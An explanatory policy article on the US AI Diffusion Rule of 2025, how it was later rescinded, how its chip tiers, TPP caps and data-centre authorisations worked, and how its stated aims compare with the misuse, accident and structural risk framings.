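# The AI Diffusion Rule and what replaced it, 2025–2026: how changing official aims reshaped a US control on computing power

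## Chip export controls and the three risks they are said to reduce

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US regulation on exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the weights of the most capable AI models. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, published the rule in the last days of the Biden administration as the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". The rule would have capped exports of advanced chips to most of the world. The Trump administration declined to enforce it and eventually removed it.

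People who worry about AI disagree about whether the main danger is deliberate misuse, accidents, or the effects of competition over AI on states and markets. Compute governance means using control over AI chips and computing power to influence who develops AI and how. It can look like a remedy that all of them could support. The United States has tried several versions of it in quick succession, for changing reasons.

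Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, is the fullest single source for most of the dates between the rule's publication and its removal.

- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule and gives companies 120 days, until 15 May, to comply.
- April 2025: the Trump administration places new restrictions on exports of certain companies' AI chips.
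- 13 May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- July 2025: the administration's AI Action Plan calls for exports of American AI technology, from hardware to applications, to every country willing to join an American "AI alliance".
- 15 January 2026: BIS stops presuming that it will refuse licences for chips of the Nvidia H200 class bound for China and Macau, and starts to judge applications one by one.
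- May 2026: BIS reminds exporters that the chip controls older than the AI Diffusion Rule still bind them.
- 19 November 2026: BIS publishes a rule on remote access, the use of chips in someone else's data centre, and in the same document formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS announced the rule's "rescission" in May 2025, but its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), reported only that officials had been told not to enforce the rule and that BIS planned to withdraw it formally later. A US regulation stays in the Code of Federal Regulations until the agency publishes another one that removes it, so for eighteen months the Code contained a worldwide licence requirement that nobody applied. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the rule "has never been enforced". When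 BIS formally rescinded the rule, it kept one licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### How a US export control works

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Exporters start with the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a technical description and a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers) and the letter gives the kind of item (A for equipment, E for technology). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Paragraphs marked ".z" in other entries cover products that belong elsewhere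 on the list but match those chips in performance. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule imposed a worldwide licence requirement on all of these items and on the weights of certain closed models, whose developers have not published the weights. BIS created a new entry, 4E091, for the weights.

Exporters of a listed item must check whether sending it to a particular country requires a licence, which is BIS's permission for the transaction. Listing alone does not forbid the export. Other licence requirements depend on the end use or end user and apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user. Pretending not to know offers little protection. Miller & Chevalier describe how Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, supplied a customer that BIS said the company had "reason to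 know" was an alias of a Chinese military university. Cadence pleaded guilty, and the combined penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million.

A licence exception is a standing permission that lets exporters who meet its conditions ship without applying for a licence. A chip rule's effect depends heavily on its exceptions, because a broad licence requirement with generous exceptions may restrict less than a narrow one with none.

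When an exporter has to apply for a licence, the outcome depends heavily on the review standard. A presumption of approval means BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to, while a presumption of denial means it refuses unless the applicant gives it a reason to agree. Case-by-case review lies between the two and leaves BIS the most discretion. Changing the standard can therefore open up a trade that was nearly banned, without changing the control list. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January 2026 rule on sales to China, is a change of this kind.

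US export controls sort countries into lettered groups, and the most important for chips is Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relaying the news site TechCrunch, lists its members as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. The chip rules name Macau separately and treat Hong Kong as part of China. Membership in D:5 depends on US decisions about arms sales, not AI. For example, the State Department took Cambodia off its arms-embargo list in November 2025, and BIS removed the country from D:5 the following February to match. Chip rules that use D:5 therefore rely on a judgement about hostility that other officials made for other purposes.

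Factories in Asia make most AI chips, so these controls would miss them if US jurisdiction ended at the US border. The foreign direct product rule extends that jurisdiction to a foreign-made item if it is the "direct product" of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which such products are major components. Miller & Chevalier describe a June 2026 case in which BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million. Two of Bosch's German subsidiaries had made sensors and automotive software using manufacturing equipment and microcontrollers derived from US technology. Because Bosch knew that the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates were the end users, the goods needed US licences even though they came from German plants.

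Companies cannot easily avoid the controls by moving the last stage of production abroad. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, shifted assembly and testing of some partly American products to South Korea after a customer was added to the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties that face special restrictions. Its compliance staff reasoned that the work in Korea made the products Korean. BIS disagreed, and the company paid about $252 million, twice the value of the transactions and the most the statute allows.

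### The 2022 and 2023 controls on China

The AI Diffusion Rule built on two earlier rounds of controls. On 7 October 2022 BIS created the list entries for advanced chips and the computers that contain them, restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers, and controlled the equipment China would need to make its own advanced chips. In a rule effective from 17 November 2023, BIS (2023) simplified the description of the controlled chips and widened the controls well beyond China. The licence requirement now covered Macau, D:5 and two further groups, D:1 and D:4, except for countries that also appear in the groups of close US partners. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries in all. Exports to D:5 and Macau faced a presumption of denial. Exports to the others had a presumption of approval, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in D:5 or Macau.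 The headquarters test also applied worldwide, so a Chinese company could not avoid the control by taking delivery in Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that BIS did not expressly say whether such a company could rent the same chips there, and many companies assumed that it could. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and extended its jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

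These rules drew objections that returned in 2025. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress relayed a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American suppliers. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and had tried to keep these as focused as possible. Other commenters asked for longer notice. BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. This is a fair point, and it also explains why the agency so often issues "interim final" rules, which take effect before it has addressed public comments.

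### Measuring a chip

A control on "advanced" chips needs a number that separates them from ordinary ones. Since 2023 the main number has been total processing performance (TPP), which the regulations define as

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic, in trillions per second. Each operation consists of one multiplication and one addition, hence the factor of two. Chip makers' advertised rates already count both, so they need to be multiplied only by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles.

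Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second. ("Dense" means the figure excludes a shortcut that skips zeros in the data and doubles the advertised rate.) Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of about 15,832. At 16 bits the chip does about half as many operations a second, so its TPP is about the same. The formula includes the bit length so that a chip does not score higher merely because its maker quotes a rate for less precise numbers. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in the strictest class of 3A090, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

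Officials can also add up TPP across chips to express a shipment, a data centre or a whole country's imports as one total. BIS has used TPP to set a ceiling on individual chips in January 2026, national caps in the AI Diffusion Rule, and a threshold of 12 million in the November 2026 rule. At 15,832 TPP per H100, that threshold equals about 758 H100s, close to the 750 that TechCrunch reported.

The measure's obvious weakness is that it captures only peak arithmetic. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its larger, faster memory makes it better for running large models.

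### Why computing power looks governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full statement of the case for compute governance, though it credits Tim Hwang with drawing attention to the subject in 2018. It starts from the three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, and one person's use of them does not stop another's. Chips, however, are physical objects, and the most capable models need a great many of them.

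Export controls on chips depend on four properties of computing power. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it tends to use thousands of specialised chips in big data centres that draw a lot of power. Access is excludable because a seller can withhold a chip, unlike a published algorithm. Computing power is quantifiable, as the TPP calculation shows. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of companies dominating chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. This last property probably matters most, since the foreign direct product rule has force because a chip maker can hardly do without suppliers under US jurisdiction.

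Sastry and colleagues think governments could use this position to see who is developing advanced AI, influence how resources are allocated among developers, and enforce rules against reckless or malicious work. Export controls mainly concern allocation. The other mechanisms they list include an international registry of AI chips, reports by cloud companies on large training runs, limits on how many chips can be networked together, and a joint international AI project. Several of these need technology that did not exist when they wrote.

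The paper lists many problems with controlling computing power. Better algorithms and hardware let developers do more with less, so any fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. Some dangerous systems are small and specialised, so controls on large clusters will not affect them. Buyers have reasons to smuggle chips, find legal workarounds and eventually build a separate supply chain. Monitoring can expose private and commercial secrets, and whoever controls the chips gains considerable power. The paper therefore recommends that governments exclude small-scale computing, revisit thresholds periodically, build in procedural safeguards, and use such controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting before harm occurs.

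The paper has 19 authors, from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, and says that they differ widely over which of these mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. They agree that computing power can be used to govern AI, but their joint authorship is not evidence that they support a common policy.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed terms that make these disagreements easier to see. Analysts at the time mostly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. In the misuse framing, the main danger is people who deliberately use AI to do harm; the essay's examples are faked video for political disruption and small drones that act as guided bombs. In the accident framing, the main danger is systems that behave in ways their developers did not intend. The standard example in 2019 was a self-driving car that misreads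 the road, but losing control of a much more capable system is also an accident in this sense, since nobody intends it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that the categories of misuse and accident left something out, because both look only at the last step before a harm. They used the European railway system before the First World War as a historical example. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war, although nobody misused the trains and they ran properly. Structural risks are effects of this sort, in which a technology changes what it is rational or safe for others to do. The essay's main AI example is nuclear deterrence. If AI made it easier to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, states might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part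 in the fighting.

The three framings differ in whose behaviour would have to change to reduce the risk. In the misuse framing, malicious users would have to act differently or lose access to the technology. In the accident framing, engineers would have to be more careful or more competent. The structural framing starts from the suspicion that changing any one party's behaviour would leave the risk about the same, just as another skier may set off an avalanche if the first stays at home.

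These are ways of looking at a case, and more than one can apply to the same case. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, which would make the crash an ordinary accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the braking off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who might cut the project.

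### What each framing would lead one to expect

Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not write about chip controls, so the expectations below are inferences from their account. These expectations describe the control that someone holding only one of the three views would design.

| Framing | Whom the control restricts | What it counts | What conditions it attaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Users with harmful intentions, and sellers likely to supply them | Computing power sufficient to build or run a dangerous model, and who stands behind the buyer | Customer checks, limits on end use, protection against theft and resale |
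| Accident | Anyone who trains very capable systems, allies and domestic companies included | The size of single training runs and of the clusters that make them possible | Safety tests, reports on large runs, a means of stopping them |
| Structural | Competing states and companies, the controlling state among them | Totals and shares held by each country or company | Limits that rivals accept in return, with verification |

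Of the three risks, misuse is the one export controls suit best, because they restrict sales according to the buyer and the intended use. But a buyer's headquarters country is a crude proxy for its intentions, and a limit on large clusters will not stop a malicious group that needs only a small model.

Export controls are poorly suited to reducing the risk of AI accidents. They govern what leaves the country, while American companies train many of the most capable systems at home, and a developer in California can lose control of a model as readily as one in Shenzhen. Someone who fears accidents might still favour export controls because fewer developers would mean fewer chances for something to go wrong. But that person would also want safety conditions in the licences, and would find it odd to exempt whole countries because they are friendly. It is therefore useful to check whether licences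 carry such conditions.

The structural framing can support two opposite policies. A state with a secure lead may feel able to slow down and take precautions, so a one-sided control that preserves the lead could reduce the pressure to cut corners. But the rival may read the control as an attempt to hold it down, and respond by building its own chip industry and trusting the other side less. Zwetsloot and Dafoe lean towards joint action and cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as precedents. They say joint action needs a shared definition of the problem, agreed limits, technical means to monitor compliance, and political means to punish violations. Control over chips could plausibly provide the monitoring, but it does little to meet the other requirements. The table's structural row assumes that rivals have found some way to meet them.

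### Official aims are a separate matter

Governments rarely justify a chip control in any of these terms alone. A measure's official aim, meaning the purpose the government states for it, may overlap with one of the framings or with none. BIS presented the 2022 controls as a way to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance, and wrote that advanced AI models could help in the design of weapons of mass destruction. This is close to the misuse framing. In the same passage of the 2023 rule, BIS also objected to China's goal of surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. That is a concern about relative power, which would apply even if China misused nothing.

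In May 2025 BIS promised that its actions would "maintain global AI dominance". In its press release for the remote-access rule, BIS (2026) spoke of promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology and keeping sensitive technology from those who would threaten national security. Dominance in particular addresses none of the three risks. Worrying about misuse gives no reason to care which country sells the most chips, and there is no reason to think that American systems will have fewer accidents. On the structural view, competition for dominance is part of what makes AI dangerous, unless the winner uses its lead to slow down.

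## The January 2025 country tiers and chip caps

Until 2025, most of the world was outside the US chip controls. A company in Brazil or Poland could buy any number of H100s, provided that it had no parent in an arms-embargoed country and the seller had no reason to suspect a forbidden use. The AI Diffusion Rule would have ended that. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), contrasted the earlier "simple line drawn around China" and a few other countries with a system that determined who could import advanced chips, how many they could have, where they could put them and how they had to guard them.

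### A licence requirement for the whole world

The regulatory text, reproduced in the online archive behind AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), starts by requiring a licence to export chips of the strictest class, or computers containing them, to any country. Owners also needed a licence to transfer the chips to someone else in the same country. BIS widened the foreign direct product rule to match, so a chip made in Taiwan for a buyer in Chile would also have come under US jurisdiction. Weaker chips, in the second class of 3A090, stayed under the 2023 controls.

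BIS then relaxed the requirement according to where the buyer was and where its ultimate parent had its headquarters. A company could buy chips without a licence if it and its parent's headquarters were each in the United States or one of 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. So a Brazilian company's data centre in Germany did not qualify.

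Buyers in the partner group had to sign a one-time certificate before the first shipment, promising not to pass the chips to anyone outside the group without BIS's permission. They also promised not to rent the chips to outsiders for training models covered by the new weights control. The seller had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s.

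BIS kept the presumption of denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of group D:5. It applied to companies headquartered there, wherever they operated, and to shipments of any size.

The caps applied to a middle tier of about 120 countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). BIS did not list these countries. The tier included every country not assigned to another tier, so Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India were in the same category as Kazakhstan.

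### The routes open to a middle-tier buyer

A buyer in the middle tier could get chips in several ways, each with its own limit. The conversions below use the H100's TPP of 15,832.

| Route | Limit in TPP | H100s, roughly | Who shares the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 a year | One owner, counted with its whole corporate group |
| Country allocation | 790 million for 2025–2027 | 49,900 | All buyers in the country that need licences |
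| Country allocation after government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 99,800 | The same buyers |
| National data-centre authorisation | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | One company in one country |
| Universal data-centre authorisation | No fixed total; 7% of the company's computing power in any one middle-tier country and 25% in all of them | Depends on the company's size | One company worldwide |

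BIS seems to have set the national ceilings by multiplying round numbers of H100s by the chip's TPP of 15,825. The ceilings equal exactly 40,000 H100s at the start and 320,000 at the end. Because the rule counted TPP rather than chips, a newer chip with twice the H100's performance would have used up an allowance twice as fast.

Under the low-volume exception, buyers of small quantities needed no licence, and their chips did not count against their country's allocation. The buyer certified that it was still within the yearly limit, and the seller sent BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping. For consignments of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s), the seller also had to notify BIS beforehand. BIS counted purchases at the level of the ultimate parent, so a company could not increase its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. Unrelated companies each had their own allowance,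 however, so a hundred of them could together have bought 170,000 H100s a year without a licence.

BIS offered the exception everywhere except Macau and D:5 countries but, presumably by oversight, left it out when amending its general list of the exceptions that exporters may use for groups D:1 and D:4. Read literally, the amended list closed the exception to the Middle Eastern and Central Asian countries that had come under control in 2023.

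**Licences within the country allocation.** Larger buyers needed licences, which would generally last one year instead of the usual four. Applicants had to attach a purchase order and state the shipment's total TPP. BIS presumed approval until the licences it had granted for a country reached 790 million TPP, a single total for the three years. After that, its policy was to refuse. Chips exported before 2025 did not count towards the total. The rule did not say how buyers in a country should share the allocation, so early applicants could have used it up. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the count began on 13 January 2025, four months before anyone had to comply. BIS published a running tally and last updated it that February.

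A government that gave the United States assurances could raise its country's allocation by up to 100%. The regulations did not specify what it had to promise. BIS created a list for countries that had given assurances, but published it with no countries on it.

It helps to compare these quantities with what the largest models need. The new control on weights began at models trained with 10²⁶ operations, as BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explained in announcing the rule. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If developers get 40% of that in practice, which is an assumption, then training on *N* chips takes

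$$t = \frac{10^{26}}{N \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4}\ \text{seconds}$$

This much training would take nearly five years on the 1,700 chips of one year's low-volume purchases, and about two months on the 49,900 chips of a full country allocation in a single cluster. The low-volume exception was therefore too small to be of much use for training a frontier model. The country allocation was large enough, so by itself it limited how many such clusters a country could have but did not rule them out.

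**The national authorisation.** BIS already ran a scheme in which it vetted a data-centre company once and then let it receive chips without further licences. The AI Diffusion Rule split this scheme in two. One part, the national authorisation, was open to companies based anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and a company needed a separate authorisation for each country. The cap on chips under each authorisation rose every quarter, by the equivalent of 20,000 H100s at first and 50,000 from the second quarter of 2026. Applicants had to list their current and potential customers and show that they could verify that the chips had stayed in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. Applicants from the middle tier also needed an arrangement between their government and the United States, and BIS could revoke the authorisation if either government withdrew from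 it.

These chips did not count against the country allocation either. BIS gave the example of a company that first buys chips under licences, which count against its host country's total, and then obtains a national authorisation with its own allowance. The rule did not limit how many companies in a country could do this, so the "country cap" applied only to buyers that BIS had not vetted.

Only companies with headquarters in the United States or a partner country could apply for the **universal authorisation**, which let them build data centres anywhere outside Macau and the countries in Group D:5. Instead of setting a fixed ceiling, it required a company to keep at least 75% of its advanced computing power in the United States and partner countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States, but Japanese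 or British companies, for example, had no such requirement for their home countries. When calculating these shares, companies had to count the chips owned by all their parents and subsidiaries.

### Security conditions for approved data centres

Both authorisations came with the same long list of conditions. Data centres had to meet the security standards associated with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest baseline for commercial cloud services that handle unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. Server areas could have no windows. Each data centre needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. It also needed mechanisms to detect tampering and a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. Companies had to protect shipments in transit and report losses within 30 days.

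Other conditions required companies to reject job applicants who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country, and to vet more closely those who had worked for its companies. They could have no ties to certain foreign military users, and had to disclose investors from arms-embargoed countries and stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from those countries. They were also responsible for preventing anyone from using the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses.

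Without permission from BIS, the companies could not train a model covered by the weights control in a middle-tier country or for a customer based in one. They could still run finished models for customers there.

None of the conditions in AGORA's copy of the rule required a company to test how its models behave, report the results of a training run or keep a way to stop one. In its announcement, BIS promised access to those willing to accept "safety and security mitigations", but the mitigations in the rule dealt with theft, smuggling, tampering, foreign influence and abusive customers.

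### An invented country and an American cloud company

Suppose a country called Sarovia is friendly to the United States but not on the partner list, has no agreement under the rule, and has had no chips licensed so far.

A private hospital group there wants 1,000 H100s for medical research. Their combined TPP is 15.8 million, which is within the low-volume limit, so the group signs the certificate and the seller ships the chips. If the seller sends them all in one shipment, it must notify BIS first. The order does not count against Sarovia's allocation.

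A telephone company then orders 20,000 H100s, or 317 million TPP. The order needs a licence, which BIS reviews with a presumption of approval, and uses 40% of the country's allocation. Later a group of banks jointly orders 35,000 H100s. Only about 29,900 fit within the remaining allocation, and BIS's policy is to refuse the rest.

The banks have two options. Their government can negotiate assurances with Washington. If BIS then doubles the allocation, both orders will fit, with room for another 44,800 chips. The banks could instead set up a data-centre company and seek a national authorisation. An order of 35,000 chips would have been under the ceiling even in the first quarter of 2025, and it would no longer draw on Sarovia's allocation. But the data centre would need the guards, the windowless server halls, the vetted staff and the American-accredited assessor, and Sarovia's government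 would still need an arrangement with the United States.

An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s and a universal authorisation would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States, and at least 750,000 in the United States and partner countries combined. It could place up to 250,000 in the middle tier, but no more than 70,000 in any one country there, such as Sarovia, so placing all 250,000 would take at least four countries. To place 100,000 chips in Sarovia, it would have to own about 1.43 million in total. A smaller American competitor with 100,000 chips could place only 7,000 there.

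The Sarovian banks' company could in principle reach 320,000 H100s by 2027, more than four times the American company's 70,000. So the rule left the middle tier open to local companies as well as American cloud providers, although a local company would first have to raise the money and meet BIS's requirements.

### The reasons BIS gave

BIS gave its reasons for the rule in the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS first says that experts across the government have found that AI models, as they improve, will help malicious actors. It then cites the US intelligence community's February 2024 threat assessment for four dangers: advanced military and intelligence applications, weapons of mass destruction within reach of non-experts, powerful offensive cyber operations, and human rights violations such as mass surveillance.

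In the preamble, BIS wrote most about weapons. It said that a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences could supply procedures and troubleshooting advice that would let non-experts design and make chemical or biological weapons at low cost. It also cited an April 2024 Department of Homeland Security report, which found that AI may lower the barriers to such weapons for both states and non-state groups. BIS named cyber operations and surveillance as dangers in the opening findings but did not elaborate on them there.

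Weapons, hacking and surveillance all belong to the misuse framing. Military applications are harder to classify. Washington may see an arms-embargoed state that equips its forces with AI as misusing American technology, but concern about how strong those forces become is about relative power, which is closer to the structural framing. The intelligence finding includes military uses but does not specify what balance of power the controls should preserve.

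Other statements were plainly about relative power. The preamble cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which national security requires that the United States keep its leadership in science, technology and manufacturing. In BIS's press release, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, spoke of a duty to "preserve and extend American AI leadership" and said that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. This aim about where computing power should be would address a structural risk only if an American lead made competition less dangerous, and the press release does not include an argument that it would. BIS did place the licence requirement in the "Regional stability" section of its regulations, but that heading predated the rule.

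Loss of human control does not appear in those opening findings or in the press release. The press release also omits other kinds of accident and the possibility that the controls might themselves intensify a race. Sullivan's remark about training infrastructure could appeal to someone who fears accidents, because fewer places would need watching, but BIS did not make that argument.

The caps fit some of these reasons better than others. Customer vetting and secure buildings suit the misuse framing. National totals and company shares are closer to the structural framing, except that the United States set the limits for other countries and accepted none on its own total.

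### The case for the design

In January 2025, Lennart Heim's analysis for RAND, an American research organisation, presented the framework as a way for the United States and its main partners to keep their lead in AI, manage the security risks and let useful technology spread at the same time. These aims help explain why the rule was so complicated. A ban would serve security but limit diffusion, and open sales would do the reverse. The small-order exception and the authorisations let chips spread, the conditions made them harder to steal or divert, and the company shares kept most of them in the inner group.

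The best argument for controlling chip exports worldwide is that smuggling moves to countries without controls. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that the Biden administration extended controls to Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, partly because it feared that chips would pass through them to China, and that smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. If Washington adds Southeast Asian countries, smuggling may shift to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. To avoid repeatedly adding countries, officials might return to something like three tiers, with strict controls on arms-embargoed states, looser ones on a broad middle group and few or none on close allies. Carnegie thought that the Trump administration could build a simpler and stronger version.

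This is a persuasive argument for a worldwide licence requirement, but it gives less support to the particular caps. A cap on each country limits how many licensed chips can leak through it, but smugglers would have good reason to use the low-volume exception, where buyers certify their own purchases. They might also use the partner countries, where sellers could ship thousands of chips before BIS saw a certificate.

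A second advantage was bargaining power. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* observed that BIS, by restricting exports everywhere and then granting exemptions, gained considerable leverage to make data-centre companies track and report on their chips. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), published the day the rule was released, likewise described it as an attempt to set the export and security terms for the market that will produce the most powerful AI systems. On this reading, the caps mattered mostly because they gave companies a reason to seek an authorisation, which let them obtain more than their country's share of chips if they met American security standards.

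### Whether the caps would bind

One defence of the caps is that only a handful of countries would ever reach them. The CSIS paper responds by naming Malaysia, India and others. Most of the 120 countries had no prospect of buying 49,900 H100s by 2027, but the few that did were the ones building large data centres, so the caps could still affect much of the middle tier's demand.

But the dispute leaves out the authorisations. A Malaysian or Indian company with a national authorisation would have had its own ceiling, more than six times its country's basic allocation by 2027, and American cloud companies could have added chips under their own authorisations. The conditions and the need for Washington's approval would therefore have constrained a country with big ambitions before the 790 million allocation did. The allocation would mostly have restrained mid-sized buyers, which were too large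 for the low-volume exception but too small for the security programme to be worth its cost.

Another objection is that computing power was the wrong thing to cap. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that US policymakers never settled which harm they wanted to prevent, so computing power, chosen as a proxy for that harm, gradually became the objective. Software for targeting, autonomous weapons and cyber operations can run on less restricted hardware if it has good algorithms and well-chosen data. The paper proposes defining weaponisation by intent, demonstrated capability and international humanitarian law, and setting export-control thresholds using adversarial tests of what systems can do.

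This objection is strong when applied to misuse by small groups. The preamble's example, a specialised model of compounds or biological sequences, need not be very large, and 1,700 H100s a year without a licence would supply much of the computing power needed to build one. The objection is weaker when applied to states that want to train frontier models, because those models need big clusters. Exporters also cannot easily apply the alternative, since they can multiply a chip's TPP by the number of chips in an order but cannot test a model that a customer has yet to train.

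Fixed limits also become outdated. Sastry and colleagues had warned of this for compute thresholds in general, and Rhodium Group thought the caps risked becoming obsolete as AI changed. Sytsma (2026) doesn't discuss this rule, but argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that a capability usually gets cheaper to copy once someone has shown it is possible, so more actors find it worth acquiring. A TPP cap accounts for faster chips, which use up the cap sooner, but not for better algorithms, which let the same 790 million TPP achieve more every year.

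BIS answered that a three-year schedule would give companies predictability. It declined to set figures for later years because security needs, geopolitics and the industry were all changing, and it planned to review the allocations every year. This is a reasonable reply for the years after 2027. Within the three years, however, the national ceilings rose eightfold while better algorithms would have made each chip more useful, and both changes would have loosened the controls.

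### Paperwork, and allies outside the partner group

Companies with a data-centre authorisation had to send BIS inventories every January and July, and separate reports accounting for all their chips every February and August. A company with a universal authorisation also had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site and 60 days' notice before moving them between countries. BIS would have had to keep totals for some 120 countries and check each company against quarterly ceilings. Rhodium Group called the design highly interventionist and thought some of its ratios and caps defied market logic.

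BIS could reply that a universal authorisation spared companies from applying for a licence every time, that the agency aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days, and that it had promised to add no conditions beyond the published ones. The benefit depended on the country. An authorisation might well have saved a company work in the Gulf states, where licences were already required. In Brazil or Poland, where companies had not needed licences before, it only removed a burden that the same rule had created.

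The partner list left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members and 19 of NATO's 32. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes that allies in the middle tier were among the rule's critics. Rhodium Group complained that the tiers split the EU's internal market. For example, the certificate for partner countries required a German company that bought chips without a licence to promise not to pass them to a company in Poland unless BIS agreed, although goods otherwise move freely between the two countries.

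The defence of placing some allies in the middle tier is that even a loyal military ally can have a customs service that misses smuggled chips. Carnegie's account of how smuggling moves gives some reason to keep the top tier small. Middle-tier allies could also double their allocations by agreement, and their companies could seek national authorisations.

That defence would be more convincing if BIS had tied the list to enforcement. The regulations name the partners but set no test that another country could pass to join them. Poland could have tightened its customs checks, signed assurances and doubled its allocation, and still been in the middle tier. A published standard would have reduced BIS's discretion somewhat, but it would have given excluded allies a reason to improve their controls.

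### Concentration of computing power

Objections about concentrated power are more fundamental, because BIS partly intended that concentration. American companies with universal authorisations had to keep at least half their advanced computing power in one country. Since the limits abroad were percentages, the companies with the most chips could place the most in any middle-tier country, as Sarovia's two American suppliers illustrate. No company from the middle tier could apply for a universal authorisation, however secure its data centres.

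*The LLM Mirage* argues that once regulators treat frontier infrastructure as the thing to control, the firms that already own it gain the power to set the agenda. Harithas doubted that middle-tier countries would accept permanent dependence on the United States. The rule gave them reason not to, because their allocations and their companies' authorisations depended on decisions that Washington could change, and the schedule stopped at 2027.

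Supporters of concentration accept much of this description and think the result desirable. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* argues that every major AI company is constrained by computing power, both in developing models and in deploying them, and that controlling it is therefore the most promising way to steer AI power towards America and its partners and away from its adversaries. Someone who expects the alternative to be Chinese predominance may find American concentration the lesser danger. But that is a judgement about which state should hold the power, so it gives no reassurance to people who worry about any one state or a few companies holding it.

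Fear of accidents could also be a reason to concentrate computing power in a few countries. BIS (2025) had received 67 comments on the rule by the time the comment period closed in May 2025. In its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, connected the framework with a coordinated pause on dangerous AI development. Governments could halt large training runs more easily if they knew where the big clusters were and only a few countries had them. The chip records that companies had to give BIS would have helped locate the clusters.

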